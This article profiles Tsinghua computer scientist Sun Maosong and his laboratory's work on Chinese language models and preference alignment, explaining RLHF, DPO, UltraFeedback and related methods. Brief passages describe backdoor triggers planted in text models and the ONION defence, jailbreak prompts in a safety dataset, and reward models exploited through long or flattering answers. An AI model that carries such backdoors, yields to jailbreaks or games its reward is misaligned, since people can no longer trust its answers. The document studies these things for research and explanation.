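# Sun Maosong on large-model risks, AI ethics and preference alignment

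## Sun Maosong, the Tsinghua laboratory and the basics of preference training

Sun Maosong (孙茂松) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Sun long headed the university's natural language processing laboratory, THUNLP, and is executive vice dean of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Sun has also co-written a series of papers on aligning large language models, which means training them to behave more as people want. A large language model is a neural network that is first trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and then trained further to follow instructions.

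Sun received a master's degree in computer science from Tsinghua in 1988 and a doctorate in computational linguistics from City University of Hong Kong in 2004. The date of the first degree is less certain. An old faculty profile copied on X-MOL, a portal for scientists, gives 1981, while the page *Maosong Sun (孙茂松)* on labindex, an anonymous index of AI researchers, gives 1986. The later year fits better with a master's in 1988, and 1981 may be the year Sun enrolled.

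Sun received the doctorate two years after becoming a full professor. Academia Europaea's *Maosong Sun* lists Sun as a lecturer at Tsinghua in 1990, associate professor in 1995, professor in 2002 and dean of the computer science department from 2007 to 2010. The X-MOL profile adds that Sun became the department's Communist Party secretary in 2011. Sun became executive vice dean of the AI institute in 2018, the year Tsinghua founded it, and still held the post in June 2026, when *你越深刻，就越有可能跑赢AI* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reported on a talk Sun gave. Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, elected Sun a foreign member in 2020, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main international society, made Sun a Fellow in 2022, in both cases for work outside AI safety. The ACL cited "significant contributions to Chinese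 NLP" and long service to the discipline in China.

### From word segmentation to CPM

Tsinghua set up THUNLP in the 1970s under Huang Changning, and Sun later became its principal investigator, according to *Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua University*, a page on the site of WantWords, a dictionary tool that the laboratory maintains. Academia Europaea's biography *Maosong Sun* (2020) states that Sun founded a laboratory for language processing and "Computational Humanities & Social Sciences" in 2008. THUNLP used that longer name in its 2018 news items, so the 2008 date probably marks a new name and a wider remit for the existing group.

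Its early problem was word segmentation. Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so a program has to decide where each word ends before it can do much else. The characters 研究生命 can be cut into 研究 and 生命, "to study life", or into 研究生 and 命, "graduate student" and "fate". In 1997 Sun, Shen Dayang and Huang published a practical segmenter that also labelled parts of speech. In 1998 Sun, Shen and Benjamin Tsou showed how to segment text with no dictionary or hand-made training data, using statistics on how often characters occur together. A 2009 paper by Li Zhongguo and Sun used punctuation to get training labels without hand annotation, since no word runs across a comma. THUNLP counts the 1998 paper as the first by a mainland Chinese researcher at the ACL's annual meeting, and the 2009 paper as the first in the journal *Computational Linguistics*. THUNLP reported that Sun was still presenting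 progress on segmentation in May 2010, at a technical forum run by Boeing.

Over the following decade the laboratory put much of its effort into feeding structured knowledge to language programs. Ecosyste.ms' *Repos*, a catalogue of open-source code, lists software from this work. OpenHowNet gives programs access to HowNet, a lexical database that breaks word meanings into smaller units of meaning. OpenNRE extracts relations from text, such as which person founded which company, and OpenKE turns collections of such facts into vectors that a neural network can use. ERNIE, a 2019 language model whose first author was the laboratory's Zhang Zhengyan, used such facts in its training.

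Zhang was also first author of the paper on the laboratory's first large generative model. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, released earlier in 2020, on text that was 93% English, and did not publish its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. In *CPM*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) responded with a Chinese model of 2.6 billion parameters, trained for two weeks on 64 graphics processors with 100 gigabytes of Chinese text. Earlier Chinese models mostly split text into single characters, which lost some of the meaning of longer words. Building on the earlier segmentation work, the CPM team first segmented its corpus into words, then used it to build a vocabulary of both characters and words.

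CPM could do some tasks without being trained on them. When choosing which of ten idioms fit a gap in a passage, the largest model was right 68.5% of the time, slightly better than the smallest model after training on the task (65.7%). Zhang and colleagues also found that the small and medium models scored about the same at sorting news headlines, 62.6% and 61.8%, while the large one scored 70.3%. They concluded that "the magic of the model size is not linear" and sets in above some boundary. This is an early version of the idea of emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow. The evidence is thin, because they tested only three model sizes, and accuracy on a similar task, sorting app descriptions, rose fairly steadily from 58.4% to 63.5% to 70.8%.

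*CPM-2* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) describes a much bigger successor, a Chinese and English model with 11 billion parameters, and a 198-billion-parameter version that uses only some of its parameters for each token. To save computing power, the researchers trained first on Chinese and then on both languages, and used parts of the resulting model as a starting point for the largest one. On Chinese school arithmetic problems, the 11-billion-parameter model got 69.4% right, against 61.6% for mT5-XXL, a Google model of about the same size.

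They also tested prompt tuning, which adapts such a model to a new task by training only a short run of artificial tokens inserted into the input, while the model's own parameters stay frozen. With 100 of these tokens, each a list of 4,096 numbers, training adjusts 409,600 numbers, equal to 0.0037% of the model's 11 billion parameters. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems was about two points lower than with retraining the whole model, and memory use fell by as much as half on some tasks. However, training took longer because the method needed many more steps, and results on a search-ranking task were clearly worse.

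Much of this work passed to Sun's students and younger colleagues. Liu Zhiyuan entered Tsinghua as an undergraduate in 2002 and did graduate work under Sun. He is now an associate professor there and a co-founder of ModelBest (面壁智能), which builds small, efficient language models to run on users' own devices. *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026), a history of AI at Tsinghua by the Chinese business outlet 大象财局, treats Liu as one of Sun's main heirs. The MiniCPM models from ModelBest and the laboratory keep the CPM name.

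The leading names on the alignment papers are younger still. Cui Ganqu and Yuan Lifan are listed first and second on both UltraFeedback, a large set of preference data, and PRIME, a method for rewarding steps of reasoning. Ding Ning is third on UltraFeedback and last on PRIME. Yu Tianyu and Yao Yuan lead RLHF-V, which deals with models that describe images. Lin Yankai and Xie Ruobing, who also co-wrote UltraFeedback, have older ties to the laboratory. THUNLP's *People* (2013), a list that the laboratory kept updating until at least 2017, includes them among the students who joined in 2014.

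### The rest of the record, and what a name on a paper means

Alignment is a small part of Sun's co-authored work. In papers that continue the work of CPM-2, he and his colleagues worked on prompt learning, which recasts a task as text for the model to complete, and on parameter-efficient tuning, which changes only a small share of a model's parameters. Members of the laboratory also led *Pre-Trained Models* (2021), a broad survey of the field.

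Another group of papers is about turning language models into agents. ToolLLM trains models to call more than 16,000 real online services, ChatDev has several models play the roles in a software company and write programs together, and AgentVerse studies how groups of agents cooperate. C-Eval tests models on Chinese multiple-choice exam questions from middle school to professional level, and OlympiadBench tests them on competition problems in mathematics and physics. The legal papers deal with finding similar cases and matching opposing arguments. They go back to the CAIL challenge of 2018, in which teams had to predict the charge, the relevant law and the prison term from the written facts of a criminal case.

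The security work is closest to AI safety in the usual sense. A backdoor is a flaw that somebody hides in a model, usually by tampering with its training, so that the model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain trigger. Papers from the laboratory tested how easily text models pick up such flaws and whether existing defences detect them. One of them, *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, dealt with backdoors planted in a general-purpose model before anyone adapts it to a particular task. The laboratory also released OpenAttack, a toolkit for a related problem. It rewords inputs in ways that should not change a human reader's judgement and counts how often a model's answer changes anyway.

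Qi Fanchao, Sun and colleagues proposed a defence called ONION in 2021. It relies on trigger words usually looking out of place in a sentence. A separate language model scores how natural the sentence is, then scores it again with each word removed in turn. If removing a word makes the sentence much more natural, ONION deletes that word before the text reaches the protected model. This works for odd words but does little against a trigger that reads as normal prose, such as a particular sentence structure. The same laboratory published an attack of that kind.

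The author lists give some hints about how much of this work is Sun's own, but they can't settle it. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last places usually go to senior people who run the group, raise the money or supervise the students. The computer science bibliography dblp, where Sun's entry is *Maosong Sun 0001*, lists him last on UltraFeedback, ToolLLM, ChatDev and OlympiadBench, second to last on AgentVerse and third from last on PRIME. Both CPM papers also mark Liu Zhiyuan and Huang Minlie as corresponding authors, the people who answer for the work, and CPM-2 adds Han Wentao. Sun is last on both papers and is not marked as a corresponding author.

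For January to March 2025 alone, dblp lists 27 preprints with Sun's name on them, about two a week. Nobody designs experiments and writes text for two papers a week, so Sun's part in most of them was probably supervision, advice or support. That can still matter a great deal, because the head of a laboratory has a large say in which problems students take up, and THUNLP's news items from 2018 name Sun, with Liu, as supervisor of several doctoral students. But a late place on a list of twelve or twenty-three people is poor evidence that Sun came up with a method, and worse evidence that a sentence in the introduction about the dangers of AI is Sun's opinion. The talks and interviews Sun has given alone are better sources for Sun's opinions.

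### How preference training works

Neither CPM model learned from preferences. Models of this kind learn to produce likely text, which can be rude, false or irrelevant. Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a formula for a good one, and preference training is based on such comparisons.

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that a judge preferred (the winner) and an answer $y_l$ that the judge liked less (the loser). Developers collect many thousands of these. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judges are people, and their choices first go into training a reward model. This is a second network, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number $r(x, y)$, the score. Its training minimises

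$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the difference between two scores becomes a probability that the first answer wins. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, that probability is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. If the reward model has the scores the wrong way round, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Only differences count. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

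Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people like, so without a constraint, a language model trained hard against it will find bad answers that score well, for instance by being long or flattering. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

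Human comparisons are slow and expensive. With AI feedback, a strong language model compares the answers instead, usually following written instructions on what to look for, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. Anthropic used this method in 2022 to train a model to be harmless, and UltraFeedback used it to build its data set. Each comparison costs much less, but the judge's mistakes go into the data, and AI judges have known weaknesses, including a bias toward longer answers and answers in their own style. Agreement between an AI judge and human raters should be measured each time, since a judge that is good at spotting rudeness may be bad at spotting a wrong date.

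Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, does without the separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It trains the language model on the pairs directly, with this loss:

$$L_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

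$D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over those pairs. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{ref}(y|x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model. $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses, often around 0.1, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function.

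The formula comes out of RLHF by a short piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the model that best balances a high reward against the drift penalty has a known form: it gives each answer the reference probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

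$Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, which both answers in a pair share, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining difference into the reward model's loss gives DPO. The language model then serves as its own reward model, with the log ratio of the two probabilities as the score. PRIME later used a similar ratio to score single tokens.

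When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser. With $\beta = 0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.5)$, or about 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. With a larger $\beta$, the same shift lowers the loss more, so the model can fit the preference pairs while staying closer to the reference.

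DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less computing power, which largely explains why academic groups adopted it so quickly. But its loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall while the winning answer becomes less likely, as long as the losing one drops faster. In its basic form, DPO also learns from a fixed collection of pairs, and no new answers are scored during training. If all the answers are mediocre or the judge was careless, nothing later in training will correct that, so the results depend heavily on who wrote the answers and who compared them.

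## Training models on preferences: text, images and conflicting goals

### From UltraChat to UltraFeedback

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes UltraChat, a collection of about 1.5 million conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, one acting as the user and the other as the assistant. Because the opening line sets the topic, the team put most of its work into varying the openings. ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then questions on every subtopic. The team added questions about the 10,000 things that come up most often in Wikipedia. Other openings asked for a piece of writing, or supplied a web text to summarise or rewrite. The simulated user tended to slip into the assistant's role, so the prompts gave it a personality to play.

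Ding and colleagues then trained Meta's LLaMA-13B on these conversations. ChatGPT, which had also written the training data, graded the result 9.02 out of 10 on average, against 8.96 for Vicuna, the best other open model. That gap is tiny compared with the spread in scores between individual answers, which was close to a full point.

UltraChat only gives a model examples to copy, whereas UltraFeedback adds comparisons between better and worse answers. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six collections. About 10,000 came from UltraChat and another 10,000 from Evol-Instruct, whose prompts a language model had made progressively harder. ShareGPT, where people post their ChatGPT conversations, supplied 20,000, and about 21,000 came from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats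 popular misconceptions, and FalseQA, which tests whether it goes along with a false premise.

For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 17, collecting 255,864 answers in total. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Pythia-12B and included several sizes of the same model family. Models in one family write in a similar style, so the same style appeared in both good and bad answers. This made a reward model less likely to score answers on style instead of quality.

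GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following (whether the answer does what the prompt asked), truthfulness (whether it fits the prompt and the facts), honesty (whether it admits uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness (whether it is useful and correct). Written guidelines explained each score, and GPT-4 had to give a reason for each score it gave. It received all four answers together so that it could compare them. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own answers. OpenAI's models came out best on all four aspects, which is no surprise for 2023, but the scores don't show how much GPT-4 favoured its own style.

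In a separate step, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer, as a tutor might, and gave it one overall score out of ten. Most of the "over 1 million" items of feedback that Cui and colleagues report are aspect scores, four for each answer. The feedback yielded 340,025 preference pairs.

### The reward model and its tests

UltraRM, the reward model, has 13 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues trained it on these pairs and about 410,000 from three older data sets, with a small change to the usual loss:

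$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is the gap between the two answers' annotated scores, rescaled to at most 1, so a clear winner has to outscore the loser by more than a narrow winner does. On four sets of human comparisons, UltraRM picked the same winner as people 71.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When trained only on UltraFeedback, it agreed with people 66.8% of the time, still ahead of the best open rival with results on all four sets (60.1%).

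UltraCM, a separate model trained on the critiques, writes its own. GPT-4 rated UltraCM's critiques 5.92 out of 7, just below those of GPT-3.5 (6.17) and above those of the best competing open model (5.41).

A reward model can improve answers without further training of the chat model. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. On the AlpacaEval test, UltraLM-13B, a chat model from the same laboratory, beat an older OpenAI model in 76.5% of comparisons with a single answer, 84.6% when the reward model chose between two, and 91.5% when it chose from sixteen.

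Cui and colleagues also trained UltraLM with UltraRM as the reward model, using PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. UltraLM's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 80.7% to 86.3%. Against GPT-3.5, it rose from 39.9% to 57.8% on Evol-Instruct prompts and from 38.2% to 64.9% on UltraChat prompts. The average score on standard knowledge and reading tests rose only from 63.3 to 64.3, so the training mostly changed how the model answers and added little to its knowledge.

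These tests favor the method because GPT-4 picked the winners and the reward model had learned GPT-4's preferences. The two tests with the largest gains also drew on the same sources as the training prompts, although the team had removed 48 items that overlapped with the test sets.

### How well GPT-4 stands in for people

Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4 against three students, who compared 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. Random guessing among win, tie and loss would give 33%. By this measure, GPT-4 predicts a student's verdict about as well as another student would, which is a fair defence of using it. But these agreement rates also mean that any single preference pair is quite noisy.

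The students and GPT-4 also gave similar average win rates, but only because their differences across prompt sets largely cancelled out. On the 266 pairs where at least two students agreed, the PPO-trained model won 64.3% by the students' votes and 67.3% by GPT-4's. On UltraChat prompts, the students gave it 46.3% and GPT-4 gave it 61.0%, while on Evol-Instruct prompts the students gave it 68.1% and GPT-4 gave it 57.1%. An expert worked out the correct answers to the reasoning questions, and the results were closer to the students' verdicts than to GPT-4's.

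Cui and colleagues warn that an answer's position, as well as its length and style, can sway an AI judge, sometimes severely. On one data set, SteamSHP, an older reward model that reads both answers at once, picked the better answer 72.0% of the time when that answer came first and 38.8% when it came second. Shuffling the order, as the team did in its win-rate tests, corrects for this fairly well. Length bias is harder to correct, and the team's evidence that UltraRM does not simply reward long answers is a single example in which it scored a shorter one higher.

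GPT-4's scores reflect OpenAI's training and the guidelines that the Tsinghua team wrote, not the preferences of any identifiable group of people. Another team could have used GPT-4 with guidelines that favored other qualities and got different winners.

### Errors, repairs and later use

UltraFeedback became widely known through Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model released in 2023 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. The model's training data needed one winning and one losing answer per prompt. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that the answer with the highest score became the winner and one of the other three, picked at random, became the loser. That left about 61,100 pairs for training. With this method, an answer with a falsely high score was almost sure to become a winner.

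Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found such answers in the data when it sorted the winners by score. They had a perfect 10 next to a scathing critique. In its notes on Hugging Face, Argilla put the number of problem examples at about 2,000, which is under 1% of all answers but could affect about 3% of the prompts.

Argilla repaired the data by ignoring the overall score and picking winners by the mean of the four aspect scores. This changed the winner for about half of the prompts, according to dvilasuero, who edited the notes. Two thousand errors can't explain a change that large. Ties and near-ties probably account for much of it, and for many prompts the "best" answer evidently depends on how one asks GPT-4. Argilla's Notus model, trained on the new pairs, beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval.

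The other known defect is test contamination. UltraFeedback contains the questions from TruthfulQA, a common benchmark, so a model trained on the data has already seen the test questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this among several overlaps found by searching for shared eight-word sequences. Cui and colleagues had checked only the three test sets they used, and advised others to check theirs. Argilla later published a version without the TruthfulQA prompts, and Hugging Face includes it in *preference datasets for dpo*.

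The leak may matter less than it seems. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), training on UltraFeedback raised a model's truthfulness score from 56.6 to 69.3. Training on only the 811 TruthfulQA prompts lowered it slightly, to 55.7, while training on only the FLAN prompts raised it to 62.4. The 811 examples may be too few to have much effect, but the FLAN result shows that at least part of the gain doesn't depend on leaked questions.

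Researchers still use UltraFeedback in 2026, though sometimes they keep little more than the prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares the original answer pairs with newly selected ones for the same prompts. The original pairs raised a model's average score on four tests by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best new selection raised it by 0.137. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat test. The best new selection produced a much weaker reward model than the original pairs did, but another selection beat the original pairs on both the test average and the quality of the reward model.

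Others replace the judge. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) relabels the pairs with PairRM, an open ranking model, so that the same judge compares all the answers in the experiment. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps GPT-4 as the judge and uses UltraFeedback and the original scoring prompt with newer Qwen3 models.

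### When the goals conflict

Averaging the four aspect scores avoids the faulty overall score but can favor a less truthful answer. Suppose answer A scores 5 for instruction-following, 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, a mean of 4.0. Answer B scores 4, 4, 4 and 3, a mean of 3.75. A wins, so training pushes the model toward A. If truthfulness counted twice, A would average 3.6 and B 3.8, and B would win. Somebody has to choose the weighting, because the right one can't be worked out from the scores.

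*Helpful or Safe?* uses 500 random pairs to examine whether the one-winner version of UltraFeedback favors helpfulness or safety. Two general-purpose reward models picked the same winners as the data set 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A scorer trained on safety data did so only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. Cui and colleagues had not added any safety-focused conversations, and most of the prompts probably have little to do with safety. The labels seem largely unrelated to safety, with at most a slight bias against it.

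Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, leave part of the choice to the user. Their method, CPO, starts by adding labels to the prompts in the training data, such as a helpfulness score of 5 or a harmlessness score of 1, that match the answer that follows. The model thereby learns what answers at each level look like, and a user can later ask for a level. Next comes a variant of DPO that picks the winner of each pair by a combined score:

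$$R = \sum_i \omega_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the user set a target } c_i \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the answer's score on goal $i$, $\omega_i$ is the weight of that goal, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly a missed target counts. An answer loses points when its score is far from a target in either direction, while a higher score is always better on goals without a target.

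With equal weights, $\lambda = 1$ and a truthfulness target of 5, the formula gives A $(5 - 3 + 4 + 5)/4 = 2.75$ and B $(4 - 1 + 4 + 3)/4 = 2.5$. A still scores higher because a target at the top of the scale lowers both scores by the same amount. With a weight of 0.4 on truthfulness and 0.2 on each of the others, B scores higher, by 1.8 to 1.6. The labels give the user some control, since the model has learned to link answers like A with a truthfulness score of 2, but the developer's weights still decide close cases.

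Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to be helpful, honest and harmless. Scores for helpfulness and honesty came from UltraFeedback. For harmlessness, they used an Anthropic data set and their own UltraSafety, which has 3,000 harmful requests, each with a jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a model's refusals) and four answers. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 10, and the harmlessness test used 200 jailbreak attempts.

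| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO (one goal after another) | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, helpfulness set to 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, honesty set to 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness set to 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

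Their headline average for CPO is 7.69, but no row in this table reaches it. They got it by taking the best setting for each goal, which assumes the user always knows what kind of question is coming. No single setting beats Curry-DPO's average, and asking for harmlessness alone cuts helpfulness to 4.09. The goals still conflict, but the user can now choose which to favor.

Setting several targets at once may do better. Guo and colleagues asked the model how to hide money from the police. With helpfulness and honesty set to 5, it listed offshore accounts and shell companies. When harmlessness was also set to 5, it advised against breaking the law and suggested legal ways to protect wealth. But this is only one example, and it also shows that anyone who can set the targets can ask for the harmful answer, a risk Guo and colleagues acknowledge. *One Model for All* (2026) pursues the same aim,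 on the grounds that ordinary RLHF commits a model to one average preference that its developer chose.

### Hallucinations in image descriptions

For models that describe images, the laboratory worked on a narrower goal with a clearer standard, namely that a description should mention only what the image shows. In a human evaluation reported in *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), even GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image model at the time, hallucinated in 45.9% of its responses.

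Choosing the better of two long descriptions is awkward when both contain mistakes, and the choice does not show the model which words were wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore had people correct only the false segments of a description. In each resulting pair, the corrected text was the preferred version and the original was the rejected one. They collected about 1,400 pairs, with an average of 2.65 corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 16% numbers.

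Ordinary DPO counts every token of an answer equally. Yu and colleagues gave the corrected ones more weight:

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i|x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i|x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $y_u$ stands for the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ for the corrected ones, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$ keeps long answers from gaining an advantage. With $\gamma$ set to 5, if 5 tokens out of 60 are corrections, those 5 supply 31% of the total weight instead of 8%. Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

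In the human evaluation, the share of responses with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The 34.8% reduction in the abstract covers only hallucinated objects, whose rate fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. On Object HalBench, an automatic test for common objects, the hallucination rate fell further, from 50.5% to 12.2%.

The new weighting accounts for little of this improvement. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5%, and with 146 test items, the two-point difference is about three responses. Extra training on VQAv2, an older set of human-written questions and answers about images, had alone lowered the rate to 65.1%, half of the total improvement. The corrections accounted for most of the other half. The paper's list of contributions credits Yu with the weighting method, and Sun and three other senior authors with guiding the project's design and advising on the text.

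Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the human corrections with feedback from open models. Such models are poor at grading a whole description, so the method has them check one claim at a time. The model in training writes several descriptions of the same image under identical settings, which keeps their style similar. A language model splits each description into separate claims, such as "the clock reads around 11:20", and turns each into a yes-or-no question. An open image model answers the questions, and the description with fewer rejected claims is preferred. The model is trained on the resulting pairs with DPO, then writes new descriptions for the next round. Training ran for four rounds, each with 4,000 instructions.

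By itself, this scoring rule would reward a model for claiming as little as possible, since an empty description contains no errors. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped pairs in which the winner was too short, until winners and losers differed in length by less than a word on average.

When the open model graded descriptions by splitting them into claims, human evaluators accepted 96.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 66.7% when it graded whole descriptions. This measure is generous, because a pair also passes if the two descriptions are equally good. But the model trained on the claim-based pairs also hallucinated objects in only 20.6% of its responses, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the other pairs.

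In the main experiment, LLaVA 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned from the judgements of a 34-billion-parameter one. Its hallucination rate fell from 54.5% to 10.5% on Object HalBench and from 67.1% to 44.5% in human evaluation. OmniLMM, with 12 billion parameters, learned only from its own judgements, and its rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench and from 52.7% to 35.6% in human evaluation. A model can apparently catch many of its own errors when it checks one claim at a time.

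OmniLMM's final rates were lower than GPT-4V's (13.6% and 45.9%), which is the basis for "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness" in the paper's title. The title is fair for hallucination, but when Yu and colleagues compared the two models' answers for overall quality, including helpfulness, OmniLMM won only 28.3% of the time.

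## Rewarding individual steps of reasoning: Eurus and PRIME

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so GPT-4 isn't needed to judge which of two answers is better. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) used such checks in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* to build UltraInteract, a preference data set for reasoning. Sun is the last of the paper's 15 authors. UltraInteract has 85,918 problems in mathematics, coding and logic, all with known solutions, and the team chose problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve.

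### Trees of right and wrong attempts

For each problem, a model called the actor, usually GPT-3.5 Turbo, splits the task into smaller parts and works through them in text or Python code. The team samples attempts until it has a correct one and an incorrect one. The correct attempt's branch ends there. On the incorrect attempt's branch, a Python interpreter returns the program's output or error message, GPT-4, given the known answer, explains what went wrong, and the actor tries again. This gives a new pair of attempts, and the process can continue for up to five turns. The result is a lopsided tree for each problem and 219,819 pairs in all.

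Even strong models almost never solved some of the problems, so for these the team gave the actor the correct answer and had it produce a solution. This fills gaps in the data, but some of the reasoning treated as correct may have been made up to fit the known answer.

The Eurus models learned first from the correct attempts and ordinary chat data, then from the pairs, together with those from UltraFeedback. Yuan and colleagues compared three ways of doing the second part. One was DPO. Another, KTO, treats each answer as good or bad on its own, and the third, NCA, compares answers but also tries to keep the better one likely. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent:

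| Eurus-7B | LeetCode | MATH | Mathematics over several turns | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 20.0 | 32.6 | 28.4 | 46.5 |
| With DPO | 8.3 | 28.3 | 32.4 | 44.5 |
| With KTO | 18.9 | 33.2 | 43.6 | 48.8 |
| With NCA | 14.4 | 34.2 | 38.7 | 48.1 |

The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 59.0% with NCA, slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo (57.0%) and far below GPT-4 (74.8%). DPO failed completely on this model.

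Yuan and colleagues blame DPO's objective, which only requires the winning answer to become more likely relative to the losing one. During DPO training, the implicit rewards of correct solutions fell below zero along with those of incorrect ones. With KTO and NCA, the rewards of correct solutions rose and stayed positive. Making the preferred answer less likely may not matter in chat, where a question has many acceptable answers. But a mathematics problem has few correct solutions and countless wrong ones, so when a correct solution becomes less likely, wrong ones probably become more likely.

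This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Of the three methods, those with higher final rewards for correct solutions also had better test scores, but this order would occur by chance one time in six. On the larger model, NCA did better than KTO.

The team also applied the idea to a reward model, adding two terms to the usual loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

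The new terms push the scores of correct attempts above zero and the scores of incorrect attempts below zero. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, accuracy was 87.0% with these terms and 77.5% without them.

### A score for every step

A solution can contain a false step and still reach the right answer, or go wrong only in its last line. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so it doesn't show which steps were correct. A process reward model scores each step, but it usually needs labels for the steps. Math-Shepherd, an earlier method, gets these labels by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and counting how often the result is correct. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 continuations.

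Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to get step scores from a reward model trained only on final correctness. Sun is not an author of this paper, though Cui Ganqu, Ding Ning and Liu Zhiyuan are. The reward is the log ratio known from DPO, with the prompt left out for brevity:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the reward model, which is itself a language model, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the reference model. Since a language model writes one token at a time, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

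$$r(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t|y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t|y_{<t})}$$

Training pushes $\sigma(r(y))$ towards 1 for correct answers and towards 0 for incorrect ones. The labels apply only to whole answers, but $r_t$ scores each token.

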